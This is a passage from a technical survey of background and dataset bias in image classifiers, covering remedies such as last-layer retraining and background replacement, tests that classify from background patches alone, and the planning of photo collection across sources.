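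Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on joined pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with an easy digit above a harder object. When the digit always matched the correct label in training, the networks ignored the object and got every mismatched picture wrong. Yet a new final layer, fitted to balanced pictures using the same features, could still tell handwritten 7s from 9s and coats from dresses. It could tell cars from trucks only if the digit had been wrong in some of the training pictures, though 1% of them was enough.

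The remedy is to train the network as usual, then fit a new final layer to its features using a small set of held-out pictures in which every combination of object and setting is equally common. The second step is logistic regression and takes minutes.

Zaazou and Thomas report that this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 67.4% to 92.2% with SigLIP 2's features. They also pasted images of women into kitchens and men into construction sites, then tested whether a classifier could distinguish the women from the men. On this task, retraining the last layer on CLIP's features raised worst-group accuracy from 23.4% to 66.8%, but the classifier still got about a third of the worst group wrong.

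The main practical obstacle is the need for a balanced set, as *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) makes clear. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) pointed out that a network can also discard useful information before its last layer, and that no reweighting can recover it. They fitted the new classifier to selected features from all the layers and got significantly better worst-group accuracy on several standard tests.

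### DomainBed and the replies to it

By 2020 researchers had proposed many methods for training a model on several sources so that it would work on a new one. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) sorts them into four families: making features from different sources more alike, practising on sources held back during training, varying the training pictures, and constraining the solution, for example by protecting performance on the worst group. Researchers had tested the methods on different datasets, with different networks and amounts of tuning.

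Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on invariant risk minimisation, built DomainBed to compare such methods on equal terms (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). DomainBed covered nine methods and seven image collections, each with several sources. When they implemented ordinary training carefully, it performed as well as the best specialised methods.

They also insisted that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. With the coloured digits, for example, a developer who chose λ by accuracy on held-out pictures from the two training sources would set it to zero, because colour predicts the label better than shape does in those sources. Choosing λ by accuracy on the test source would avoid this mistake, but it requires pictures that the developer is not supposed to have.

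One of the collections, VLCS, combines the four datasets that Khosla and colleagues used. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports average accuracies on the dataset left out of training, with settings chosen using the training datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy on VLCS |
|---|---|
| Group robust optimisation | 76.7% |
| Ordinary training | 77.5% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 78.5% |
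| CORAL, which matches feature statistics across sources | 78.8% |

These differences are about as large as the uncertainty in the individual results. Ordinary training can match the specialised methods and still perform poorly. On the camera-trap pictures in DomainBed, it was right between 37.6% and 57.9% of the time, depending on which location was left out of training, according to *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026).

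The same work reports gains from later methods. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it lists accuracies of 83.8% for ordinary training, 85.5% for a method called Fishr and 86.4% for one called SAGM. But *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* gives 85.5% for ordinary training on PACS, so Fishr's gain is no larger than the difference between the two published baseline figures.

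In a reply from October 2026, *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average improvements of 2.1 points on PACS, 4.2 on VLCS and 3.1 on a collection of office and household objects, all with the network's features held fixed. When the researchers retrained the whole network on one division of PACS, with photographs left out of training, their method scored 95.0%, ordinary training 95.1% and invariant risk minimisation 95.2%. They attribute the tie to the photographs' similarity to ImageNet, which leaves little room for improvement. That explanation is plausible, but the gain remains unproven for developers who retrain the whole network, as many do.

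*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) takes the opposite approach by giving the classifier a short description of each picture's source, such as "a pencil sketch". This usually helped on PACS, especially with mid-sized models, but the gain was marginal for the largest versions of CLIP and DINOv2. Like the pneumonia network that gave different answers for different hospitals, the classifier can use a picture's source, but here the developer supplies that information openly.

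DomainBed's result and the large gains on Waterbirds are compatible. Every style in PACS contains all seven categories, so the style reveals little about the label, and mainly the style changes at test time. In Waterbirds, the setting predicts the label in training but not in the worst groups. Balancing groups or searching for stable links can correct a misleading link, but neither gives a network information about a style missing from its training data, such as sketches.

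### Why the methods need two sources

These methods need pictures from different sources to compare. When all the pictures come from one source, nothing in them shows that the setting is irrelevant to the object's category.

| Method | What happens with one source |
|---|---|
| Shared and dataset-specific weights | The same pictures train both parts, so nothing separates them |
| Group robust optimisation by source | The largest loss is the only loss, which ordinary training already minimises |
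| Invariant risk minimisation | The best final layer for the source is automatically the best for every source |
| Last-layer retraining | There are no pictures of the objects elsewhere to make a balanced set |

Dividing the collection into random halves does not create a second source because, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, the halves follow the same distribution. Dividing it by a property such as brightness produces halves that differ, but it can also create new misleading links.

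Invariant risk minimisation and group robust optimisation need several sources that overlap in the categories they contain. Suppose all the soup pictures come from shop A and all the bean pictures from shop B. A feature that identifies the shop then classifies every picture correctly, and the same final layer works for both shops, so invariant risk minimisation does not rule it out. Group robust optimisation cannot compute a loss for soup in shop B because there are no such pictures.

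If a shopkeeper photographs every product on the same shelf, the background is the same for every category, so these methods have no link between background and category to break. Her dataset lacks pictures taken under other conditions.

In both cases, someone has to add information from outside the dataset, either pictures from elsewhere or a judgement about which parts of a picture should not matter.

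### Adapting to another continent without labels

Domain adaptation trains a model on labelled pictures together with unlabelled pictures from the place of use, which are often cheap to collect. In *Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?*, Prabhu, Selvaraju and colleagues tested four such methods across continents, but did not compare individual countries. From Dollar Street they took 2,930 labelled pictures from North America and Europe, and 8,813 pictures from Africa, Asia and South America with the labels hidden. They made a second, larger test from Flickr pictures, with North America as the labelled source.

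Two of the methods, MMD and DANN, make features from the two regions harder to tell apart. SENTRY checks whether the model gives consistent answers for altered versions of the same picture. The simplest, selective self-training, has the model label the new pictures and then trains it on the labels it assigned with at least 90% confidence.

| Training | Accuracy, Dollar Street | Accuracy, Flickr |
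|---|---|---|
| Labelled source only | 54.7% | 42.9% |
| MMD | 55.8% | 43.5% |
| DANN | 54.8% | 42.6% |
| SENTRY | 55.7% | 42.6% |
| Selective self-training | 58.7% | 45.2% |
| Labelled pictures from the new regions | 67.7% | 56.8% |

Self-training closed about a third of the gap on Dollar Street and a sixth on Flickr, and the other methods closed hardly any of it. Even these figures may overstate the benefit of adaptation, since self-training also used a modified final layer and balanced the categories. Not all of the gap comes from geography, however, because the model in the last row had well over twice as many labelled pictures as the source model.

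Making features alike across regions is a poor fit for this problem. Prabhu and colleagues found that the mix of objects within a category changes between regions. Brooms, for example, make up more of the "cleaning equipment" outside North America and Europe. Forcing the features to match can therefore align brooms with vacuum cleaners. Categories whose mix changed more also tended to lose more accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.4. The surroundings also mattered, and heat maps of the errors often highlighted the background.

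### Editing the pictures from a single source

A developer who has no pictures from elsewhere can still alter the setting in the existing ones, by hand or with a program. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that altering training pictures enforces an invariance the developer already knows about, whereas their own method was meant to discover unknown ones.

Replacing the background seems to work better than the more obvious step of deleting it, judging by Kirichenko and colleagues' table. Networks trained on birds against plain grey reached 75.2% accuracy in the worst group when the test pictures had backgrounds, compared with 91.9% for networks trained on birds with backgrounds unrelated to their type. A network that has seen only grey backgrounds has had no chance to learn to ignore trees and waves, which is a form of negative set bias.

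In the ImageNet-9 experiments, training on pictures with randomly replaced backgrounds lowered accuracy on the original pictures by 13 points. The new backgrounds have to be unrelated to the category, because a program that usually places cows on farmland would let the model rely on the background again.

Blurring the background changes the image less and avoids hard edges, but it preserves colours such as the green of a meadow. Treating only the background also leaves capture bias in the object itself. In the PlantVillage pictures, for example, blur and coloured light remained on the leaf after it was cut out.

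Changes to the whole picture can affect those traces. Randomly varying brightness, colour, sharpness and compression during training discourages the network from using these properties to predict the label. But the label sometimes depends on them. A yellow leaf may be a symptom of disease, and fine detail distinguishes many similar packages. Turning pictures grey solved the coloured digits task because colour was designed to be irrelevant there, but a developer with only one real source has no test data to confirm that a property is irrelevant.

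A more ambitious approach changes the style of the training pictures. Wei and colleagues used a network to give their training pictures the look of pictures taken at a checkout counter. The network had to learn that look from unlabelled pictures of the counter, so the method drew on a second source of images.

Pasting also leaves the viewpoint unchanged. In *PeRFception*, Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2022) converted about 18,600 videos of objects into three-dimensional models that can produce pictures from new camera positions. They also proposed swapping the backgrounds in these models to keep classifiers from overfitting to the background. Such a model could supply the missing views of a mug with its handle on the left, but it would still reproduce the lighting of the original video.

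Image generators can in principle change everything in a picture at once, including the object's shape. But they add biases of their own, and a developer who writes "a polar bear" for every picture will probably get many icy backgrounds. Biases in the original collection can also pass through the instructions. When Zeng and colleagues generated pictures from the captions of web collections, a classifier could still often tell which collection each caption came from.

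### The two-stage PlantVillage study

In *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection*, Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026) applied this kind of editing to 20,638 PlantVillage pictures of tomato, potato and pepper leaves in 15 classes. They first trained EfficientNet-B0, a small network pretrained on ImageNet, in the ordinary way, and it reached 99.13% accuracy. They then continued training it on equal shares of original pictures, leaves on black backgrounds, and leaves on backgrounds of blurred random noise.

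| Test pictures | Accuracy after the second stage |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.97% |
| Leaf on black | 96.62% |
| Background only | 23.58% |

All three sets derive from the same held-out PlantVillage pictures. Molhi and colleagues did not test the network on field photographs and left that to future work. The results therefore do not show whether the second stage would reduce the sharp drop in performance that other PlantVillage models show on such photographs.

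The scores do not show that the second training stage reduced reliance on the background, because Molhi and colleagues give no background-only score for the network after the first stage. The background-only score of 23.58% could therefore be an improvement, no change or a deterioration. The high score for leaves on black is unsurprising, since a third of the second-stage training pictures showed leaves on black.

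Molhi and colleagues summarise the result with a coefficient, the fall in accuracy from original to background-only pictures divided by the original accuracy:

$$\frac{98.97-23.58}{98.97}=0.762$$

They take this to mean that about 76% of the network's predictive ability comes from the leaf. That doesn't follow, because the largest class makes up 15.5% of the pictures. A network that learned nothing from the background and always named that class would score 0.84, and the remaining 16% would not come from any use of the background.

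The way they separated leaf from background adds another uncertainty. They used fixed colour limits, which they acknowledge can fail on discoloured leaves. A brown patch of diseased tissue may then be missing from the "leaf" picture and appear in the "background" picture, where it could help the network name the disease. The background picture also keeps the leaf's outline. However, the network had not trained on pictures with the leaf removed, so it could score lower on them just because they are unfamiliar. Mixing backgrounds during training is a reasonable idea, but this study did not measure its benefit.

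### Making vision-language models less sensitive to the background

Zaazou and Thomas tested a related idea more convincingly by altering CLIP and SigLIP 2 before fitting any classifier to the biased pictures. They had found that these models' features represent object and background in nearly separate parts, and their method relies on this separation.

First they pasted each cut-out object onto many random backgrounds and averaged the resulting features. The object's part is the same every time, while the background parts average out to something that carries no information about the object. If a is this average, rescaled to length 1, and f(x) is the model's feature list for the same object on a new background, the second step trains the model to lower

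$$L=1-\frac{f(x)\cdot a}{\|f(x)\|}$$

This method pulls all pictures of one object towards the same point, whatever the background. The researchers then froze the model and fitted an ordinary final layer to Waterbirds pictures. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Preparation of the model | CLIP, 95% matching | CLIP, 100% matching | SigLIP 2, 100% matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 24.5% | 21.9% |
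| Ordinary training on the same pasted pictures | 82.7% | 71.4% | 76.8% |
| Training towards the averaged features | 92.1% | 91.8% | 92.7% |

The columns with 100% matching are the most relevant to single-source collections, because no bird in that training data appears on the wrong background. Last-layer retraining cannot work in that case, yet the prepared models lost almost no accuracy. Random backgrounds alone account for more than two thirds of CLIP's gain (second row).

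The test was favourable in that Zaazou and Thomas prepared the models with birds and backgrounds from the same two collections that Sagawa and colleagues had used to build Waterbirds. Results on natural photographs are more informative. Worst-group accuracy rose by more than 10 points for two pairs of similar birds. It rose by 30 points for cars and trucks when every car in the training pictures was on grass and every truck on water, although the models had not been prepared with any trucks.

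The averaged features were essential. When Zaazou and Thomas instead pulled the features of all water birds towards one arbitrary point and those of all land birds towards another, the model's accuracy was 90.2% in the worst group on pasted pictures, but only 11.7% on real photographs from elsewhere. Training had removed the background from the model's features, along with much of the other information they held.

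Using as few as 50 cut-out objects came within three points of the full result if each object appeared on enough backgrounds. Using rough rectangles instead of exact outlines lowered worst-group accuracy on perfectly matched Waterbirds from 91.6% to 82.5%, a loss a developer might accept to avoid tracing outlines. As Zaazou and Thomas say, the method cannot help when the misleading cue is on the object itself, so it cannot correct for the light and sharpness of a single shop's photographs. This test did not include that kind of bias because the birds in Waterbirds came from many photographers.

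Models that answer in sentences need a different treatment, because the fault often appears as an object that is not there. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* proposes training them to forget particular associations. In its most successful version, a language model suggests which surroundings usually accompany an object, and a detector looks for them. Pictures with the object but without those surroundings go into a set to keep, and pictures with the surroundings but without the object into a set to forget. Training then minimises

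$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{keep}}\ln P+\frac{2\lambda}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\ln\Bigl(1+\bigl(P/P_0\bigr)^{\beta}\Bigr)$$

P is the probability the model assigns to the answer "yes, the object is there", and P₀ is the probability it assigned before this training. The first term rewards "yes" when the object is present. The second term falls as the model becomes less likely than before to answer "yes" when the surroundings suggest an object that is absent.

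Worst-group accuracy rose from 32.0% to 60.1% for LLaVA-1.6, from 46.3% to 62.8% for Qwen3-VL and from 47.5% to 59.2% for Qwen3.5. On POPE, the models also found more of the objects that were present, so they had not simply learned to say "no". In a sample of 4,000 POPE questions, LLaVA corrected 940 of its earlier errors and made 12 new ones.

After treatment, false reports on pictures with suggestive surroundings fell from 56–65% to about 20%. For absent objects chosen at random, the published POPE figures imply false reports in 0–9% of cases, depending on the model. The surroundings therefore still seem to influence the answers, although the two tests use different pictures.

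On Waterbirds, the same approach gave an older version of CLIP a worst-group accuracy of 79.6%, compared with 73.7% for group robust optimisation. Ordinary further training on the sorted pictures reached 77.1%, but with a lower average accuracy, 81.3% instead of 90.9%. As with Sagawa and colleagues' balanced sampling, most of the worst-group gain came from the choice of training pictures.

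## Tests that use only the background (2022 onwards)

Most remedies for single-source bias require a developer to know that the bias exists. The simplest check is to test the model on pictures from another source, but this is impossible when there is only one. A background-only test works within a single dataset. The researcher keeps a piece of each picture that shows only the surroundings and measures how often a model still predicts the object's category correctly.

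Researchers run this test in two ways. They can train a new model on only the background pieces. If it predicts the labels well, the dataset's backgrounds contain a clue to the label, although a model trained on whole pictures might ignore it. Researchers can also train a model on whole pictures and then test it on the background pieces, in which case success shows that the model responds to the background. Noyan tested the PlantVillage dataset in the first way, training a random forest on only eight pixels from each picture.

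### Recognising people without their faces

In *Evaluation of Face Datasets*, Shamir (2008) used a background-only test before such tests became common. He cut a small rectangle without face or hair from every picture in several face recognition datasets and computed 2,633 measurements of texture, edges and brightness for each rectangle. He gave the most weight to the measurements that best separated the people, then matched each test rectangle to the most similar training rectangles. He averaged the results over 50 random splits.

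| Dataset | People | Accuracy without the face | Accuracy by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAFFE | 10 | 94% | 10% |
| Yale B | 10 | 99% | 10% |
| Indian Face Dataset, women | 22 | 73% | 4.5% |
| Indian Face Dataset, men | 39 | 58% | 2.6% |
| ORL | 40 | 79% | 2.5% |
| Essex | 100 | 97% | 1% |
| Colour FERET | 994 | 13.5% | 0.1% |

Some of these scores are less surprising because the ORL rectangles usually included some clothing, and the makers of the Essex dataset deliberately gave each person a different background. JAFFE is the clearest case, because its rectangles showed only blank background that looked the same from one person to the next. Within each dataset, every person had the same number of pictures, so guessing scores one divided by the number of people.

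Shamir proposed correcting published face recognition scores for this. With C the accuracy on faces, B the accuracy on background and N the number of people, the corrected accuracy is

$$P=C-\left(B-\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

A method that names 98% of the JAFFE faces correctly would score 98 − (94 − 10) = 14%. This estimate is too low, because it assumes that the method could not have recognised from the face anyone who can also be identified from the background. C − B is the smallest possible share of pictures that the face method gets right and the background method gets wrong, so the formula is closer to a lower limit on what the face contributed.

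### Patches from object datasets

Model and Shamir (2015), in *Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks*, applied much the same method to nine object and scene datasets, using 20×20-pixel patches. Accuracy was above chance on all nine. The margin was small for datasets collected from many sources, such as PASCAL (7.6% against 5.3% by chance), and much larger for those photographed under controlled conditions, such as COIL-100 (70.6% against 1%).

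But they took most of these patches from the centre of the picture, where the object is. They argued that nobody could recognise an object from so small a piece, so the computer must have used something else. That doesn't follow, since a patch of red glaze may be enough to pick out one mug among 100 objects, even if a person couldn't tell that it came from a mug. The COIL objects also stood on a turntable that moved in small steps, so a random split puts nearly identical views in both the training and test sets.

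On NEC Animals, a classifier identified the object 33.7% of the time from patches of the bottom right corner that showed none of it, compared with 1.7% by guessing. Accuracy rose to 45.5% with corners of 200 by 200 pixels. Model and Shamir mainly suspected that this happened because all the pictures of an object had been taken in one session.

As a control, the classifier was also trained on patches from one dataset and tested on patches from another. Within each of four datasets, it told cars from animals with 63 to 73% accuracy. Across datasets, its accuracy was 48 to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. If the patches had contained general signs of fur or car paint, some of the accuracy should have carried over. Differences in resolution between the datasets might have hidden such signs, but a developer still couldn't use a clue that works in only one dataset.

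Neural networks can also use blank corners to classify images. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes a 2021 experiment in which a network trained on corners of images from Yale B identified the person 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.6% by guessing. For Kvasir, a set of pictures from inside the digestive tract, the figures were 30.8% and 12.5%. From 2022, researchers extended the test to galaxies, leaves, cancer pathology and generated images.

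### Eight plant and farm datasets

Those experiments trained networks on the background. In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (September 2026), Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues instead trained networks on whole pictures and tested them on the background. They started with four common networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them on each of eight datasets of crops, weeds and flowers. From every test picture they cut five patches of 20 by 20 pixels, one from each corner and one from the centre. They enlarged each patch to the network's input size and had the network classify it without retraining.

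Average accuracy on the patches was above chance (one divided by the number of classes) for six of the eight datasets. For four of these, it was at least ten percentage points above chance, the paper's threshold for "high" bias. Accuracy was close to chance on PlantDoc and on Oxford 102, a set of flower pictures. That would fit the varied origins of their pictures, although the networks also did poorly on PlantDoc's whole pictures (44.0%).

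### Why the baseline matters

As in Noyan's pixel test, one divided by the number of classes is a low baseline when some classes are much larger than others, because always guessing the largest class scores higher. Dalal and colleagues do not list the class sizes, but these can be inferred from their scores for random guessing.

A random guesser who chooses among K classes equally often finds 1/K of the pictures in each class, and is right about a class as often as that class occurs. If π is the share of pictures in a class, the F1 score for that class is

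$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{K\pi+1}$$

The average of this score over the classes falls as the class sizes become more unequal. With two classes, the average is enough to calculate each one's share of the pictures. The published average of 38.7% for WeedCrop implies that one class holds about 93% of the pictures, and 44.8% for OpenSprayer implies about 81%. DeepWeeds has nine classes and an average of 9.0%, which implies that the largest class holds about 52% if the other eight are roughly equal in size. The same assumption gives just over 60% for the largest class in Cassava.

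The last two columns of the table compare the two kinds of guesser. The PlantVillage figure comes from a published count of its classes.

| Dataset | Whole pictures | Patches | Naming all classes equally often | Always naming the largest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 92.2% | 91.1% | 50.0% | about 93% |
| DeepWeeds | 68.1% | 51.7% | 11.1% | about 52% |
| OpenSprayer | 93.4% | 70.2% | 50.0% | about 81% |
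| Cassava | 71.3% | 33.6% | 20.0% | about 60% |
| PlantVillage | 87.5% | 12.9% | 6.7% | 15.5% |

Accuracy on the patches is not clearly higher than the figure in the last column for any of these datasets. For DeepWeeds, the apparent excess of 40.6 points is what a network would get by labelling almost every patch as the largest class. Dalal and colleagues checked for this by discarding test pictures until every class had as few as the smallest. Accuracy on the DeepWeeds patches then fell to about the level of guessing among nine classes.

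Falling short of the last column does not prove that the patches are uninformative, though. Suppose a network names the right class for 70% of the patches in each of OpenSprayer's two classes. Its overall accuracy is 70%, worse than always naming the larger class, but it has plainly learned something from the patches. Averaging the accuracy over the classes avoids the problem, because both kinds of guesser then score 1/K:

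$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{patches of class }k\text{ named correctly}}{\text{patches of class }k}$$

By this standard, the effect held for OpenSprayer, as all four networks stayed above 50% on the balanced test set. This is the strongest result of the eight. It may not come from the background alone, though, because Dalal and colleagues did not check whether each patch was free of the plant, and a weed that fills the frame reaches the corners.

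On WeedCrop, two networks scored almost exactly 50% for accuracy, 25% for precision and 33% for F1 on the balanced patches, which are the scores for giving every patch the same label. The other two could still separate the classes to some extent. But if the smaller class makes up 7% of the pictures, the balanced test set had only about 40 pictures per class, and the researchers drew it only once. On Cassava, one network scored clearly above chance, another marginally above it, and two at or below it.

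### Why PlantVillage scores so low

A random forest reached 49.0% on PlantVillage from eight pixels, yet these much larger networks averaged 12.9% on patches of 400 pixels.

Dalal and colleagues list their 15-class version of PlantVillage as having 54,000 pictures, roughly the size of the full collection. *Intelligent smart sensing with ResNet-PCA and hybrid ML–DNN* (Alsubai, Almadhor and colleagues, 2025) gives class counts for a 15-class version that add up to 20,638, the same total as in Molhi and colleagues' study. If Dalal and colleagues also used this version, as the matching number of classes suggests, classification from the patches was less accurate on average than always guessing the largest class, tomato leaves with yellow leaf curl virus.

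The results probably differ mainly because the forest was trained only on background pixels, while the networks were trained on images that included the whole leaf. A forest trained this way will learn whatever link exists between the shade of the paper and the label. The leaf may give a network enough information that it never learns to respond much to the paper.

The enlarged patches are also unlike anything in the networks' training data. Stretching a patch from 20 by 20 pixels to 224 by 224 turns 400 pixels into 50,176, so more than 99% of them are interpolated. PlantVillage pictures are normally shrunk slightly before they enter the network, so the grain of the paper appears about 13 times larger in the patch than it did in training. The network might rely heavily on that grain in full pictures and still fail to recognise it in the enlarged patch.

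The results for the central patches support this explanation. In PlantVillage these patches mostly fall on the leaf, yet no combination of network and position scored above 19.1%. Networks that classify 87.5% of whole pictures correctly could evidently extract very little from an enlarged patch of leaf, so their failure on enlarged patches of paper is weak evidence that they don't use the paper in whole pictures.

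A better test would keep each piece of background at its normal size and cover the rest of the picture. But covering the object creates unfamiliar shapes, as the blacked-out objects in ImageNet-9 did. Swapping the background behind an intact object avoids some of these problems, but it requires an outline of the object.

A model can also depend on the background and still pass this test. Suppose a model learned from web pictures to associate ice with polar bears, and a researcher tests it on a collection in which every animal appears equally often on ice and on grass. The model would label every patch of ice "polar bear", but it would be right no more often than by guessing. Accuracy on background patches rises above guessing only if the model responds to the background and the background is linked to the label in the test pictures.

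### Transforming the whole picture

In some pictures, such as a lung scan or a photograph of a forest, every part may contain legitimate evidence of the category, so a model's success on a patch would not prove bias. Erukude and colleagues therefore altered whole pictures in ways they expected to affect the visible content and the traces of how the pictures were taken differently. They trained a VGG16 network on each altered version of six datasets and tested it on pictures altered in the same way.

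A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, here five pixels by five, which smooths away speckle but keeps edges. A wavelet transform separates coarse structure from finer detail while preserving where each occurs. A Fourier transform, which replaces the picture with the strengths of the wave patterns that compose it, lowered accuracy on every dataset and so could not separate the two kinds of clue.

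| Dataset | Origin | Original | Median filter | Wavelet | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | Many sources | 59% | 55% | 50% | 49.5% |
| Natural Images | Many sources | 85% | 81.6% | 72.8% | 70.6% |
| CT scans | Controlled | 70% | 69% | 69% | 70.5% |
| COIL-20 | Controlled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Yale Faces | Controlled | 70% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Caltech 20 | Mixed | 36.6% | 39% | 35% | 36% |

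Accuracy fell for the two collections with many sources and held steady or rose for the controlled ones. Erukude and colleagues propose treating steady or higher accuracy after the transforms as a warning sign that a network may be relying on artefacts of the photography.

The pattern is suggestive, but it could have another explanation. Twenty objects on a turntable are so easy to tell apart that a network can still identify them after losing much of the detail, whether or not the pictures contain artefacts, and a score of 100% cannot rise. Yale Faces began with only 165 photographs of 15 people, so its ten-point gain is based on few independent pictures. A median filter should also erase the faintest traces of a camera's sensor. If accuracy stays high after filtering, the clue is more likely to be something broad, such as the overall brightness of a photo session.

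A more convincing trial would leave the objects unchanged, add a known artefact to one class of a varied collection, and check whether the transforms reveal it. Erukude's related paper, *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, adds a test that cuts the picture into tiles and shuffles them. The texture of the objects remains intact, as in Zeng and colleagues' experiment with web collections.

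### Heat maps

Patches and transforms measure accuracy over a whole test set. A heat map instead deals with one picture at a time. In many networks, the last step before the final layer averages each feature over all locations in the picture. The score of category k is therefore itself an average over locations. With φ_j(r) the value of feature j at location r, w_kj its weight and R the number of locations, and leaving out any constant term,

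$$s_k=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}M_k(r),\qquad M_k(r)=\sum_j w_{kj}\,\varphi_j(r)$$

Class activation mapping displays M as colours over the picture.

In the best-known discovery made with heat maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues found a classifier that recognised horses by a watermark naming the source of the photograph. Erukude and colleagues describe a medical example from 2020, in which Majeed and colleagues used 13 networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks had classified the published pictures correctly, but only some of the heat maps centred on the lungs, while others highlighted printed text or areas outside the body.

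This method works best for watermarks and lines of text, which are visible, occupy a small area and should not influence the answer. It is less suited to the light in a shop, which is not confined to one part of the image. If a network recognises a disease by the bluish tint of one cloudy afternoon, the map may highlight the leaf, since the leaf is tinted too, and falsely reassure the researcher. The map shows which part of the image affected the score, but not which property of that part. Even the location is uncertain, because clues spread inside the network, as Wang and Lu found.

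With heat maps, a person also has to notice the pattern across many pictures. Erukude and colleagues point out that this is hard when the pictures are not aligned, or when legitimate signal could come from anywhere in the frame. Adebayo and colleagues warned in 2022 that such explanations may fail to reveal a misleading cue that the researcher does not already suspect.

### Automated searches for unexpected associations

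Newer methods try to describe suspected shortcuts in words. Domino groups the pictures on which a classifier does badly and describes each group. Distill finds the direction in a model's features that best separates correct from incorrect answers, then looks for phrases that point in the same direction. Both methods need errors to analyze, but a shortcut may cause almost none on a random split of single-source pictures.

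Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, published in October, removed the need for labels and errors. Their program audits models such as CLIP when people use them to search a collection with a word like "person". One model writes a caption for every picture in the collection, and a language model extracts the objects and descriptions mentioned, such as "smiling" or "white background". The program then ranks the pictures by how well the audited model thinks they match the word. For each description e, it compares the share p of pictures with that description near the top of the ranking and in the whole collection:

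$$\Delta(e)=p_{\text{top}}(e)-p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

It reports differences that remain clearly above or below zero when the pictures are repeatedly resampled.

In a search for "person" across a collection of faces, the model AIMv2 favoured pictures described as "Asian woman" by 18.7 points, "Asian man" by 16.9 and "smiling" by 12.3. Across several models, 14 of 15 such differences had the same direction in another collection of faces, which is good evidence that the differences came from the audited models and not from one set of pictures.

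The captions contain mistakes, but Parent and colleagues show that random ones do little harm. If the captioner mentions a description in a share α of the pictures where it is true and a share β of those where it is false, then on average

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}}(e)=(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}(e)$$

The direction is right as long as α exceeds β and both are the same at the top of the ranking as elsewhere. The second condition may not hold if the captioner and the audited model learned from similar web pictures. Suppose half the pictures contain water, both near the top and overall. The captioner never mentions water that is absent, but it mentions water in 80% of the pictures that contain it near the top and in 60% overall. The program would report a ten-point excess that does not exist.

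In another test, the descriptions found by the program were used to predict which pictures the model would rank in its top 5%. With 16 descriptions, the average AUROC was 0.93, and the older methods scored lower in most comparisons. The descriptions therefore capture the ranking well, but the associations are not necessarily wrong, since a model asked for jewellery should favour some pictures of rings.

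The trial on Waterbirds is weaker because the program extracted frequent words such as "ocean" and "forest" from the captions, and those words would be frequent whether or not the audited model linked them to birds.

The method cannot detect a background that is the same throughout a single-source collection. If every picture of every product shows the same shelf, "shelf" is as common at the top of the ranking as elsewhere, so the difference is zero. Captions also seldom mention compression, sharpness or a slight colour cast. The search is therefore better suited to finding associations a model learned in web training than traces left by one camera.

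### What each result permits one to conclude

None of these tests measures how much a model's accuracy would fall on pictures from another place. A positive result is a reason to look for such pictures before relying on the model, but they are still needed after a negative result.

| Test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model on background alone | The dataset contains a clue to the label in that region. Models trained on whole pictures may or may not use it. | This model found no clue in that region. There may be one elsewhere, including on the object. |
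| Testing an ordinary model on background alone | The model responds to the region in a way that helps it name the class, if balanced accuracy beats guessing and no part of the object is visible. | The model may ignore the region, fail to read an unfamiliar patch, or respond to a background that has no link to the label in this test. |
| Transforming whole pictures | Enough information survives to name the class. It may come from artefacts or from objects that are easy to tell apart. | The transform removed something useful. Artefacts may have contributed as well. |
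| Heat map that marks areas outside the object | Values at those places raised the score for this picture. Changing the area would show whether the answer depends on it. | The score came mainly through the object's location, possibly from its lighting or sharpness. |
| Automated search of captions | The model favours pictures with a property that captions mention. A person has to judge whether it should. | No captioned property stood out. Properties shared by every picture, or too faint to describe, remain untested. |

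## Collecting and splitting images by source (up to 2026)

A developer who has not yet taken the pictures can plan them so that the setting cannot predict the category, which is simpler than running background tests or retraining a model on an existing dataset. Noyan recommends using experimental design, the branch of statistics that deals with planning trials. The developer lists everything that varies between pictures but should not affect the answer, such as the lamp, the phone and the time of day, then controls or randomises each item.

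### Planning which pictures to take

Controlling a factor means keeping it the same in every picture. Randomising it means setting it by chance, for example by drawing lots for which phone to use. The source itself should be crossed with the category, so that every product appears in every shop in the same proportion. The table shows two ways to take 100 photographs of each of four products.

| Plan | Product | Shop A | Shop B | Shop C | Shop D |
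|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Soup | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | Beans | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | Rice | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Bad | Coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Good | Soup | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Good | Beans | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Good | Rice | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Good | Coffee | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Under the bad plan, a model can identify the product by recognising the shop. The good plan prevents this because the shop carries no information about the product. It also allows a test in an unfamiliar shop, since leaving out shop D still leaves 75 photographs of each product for training, whereas under the bad plan it would remove every photograph of coffee.

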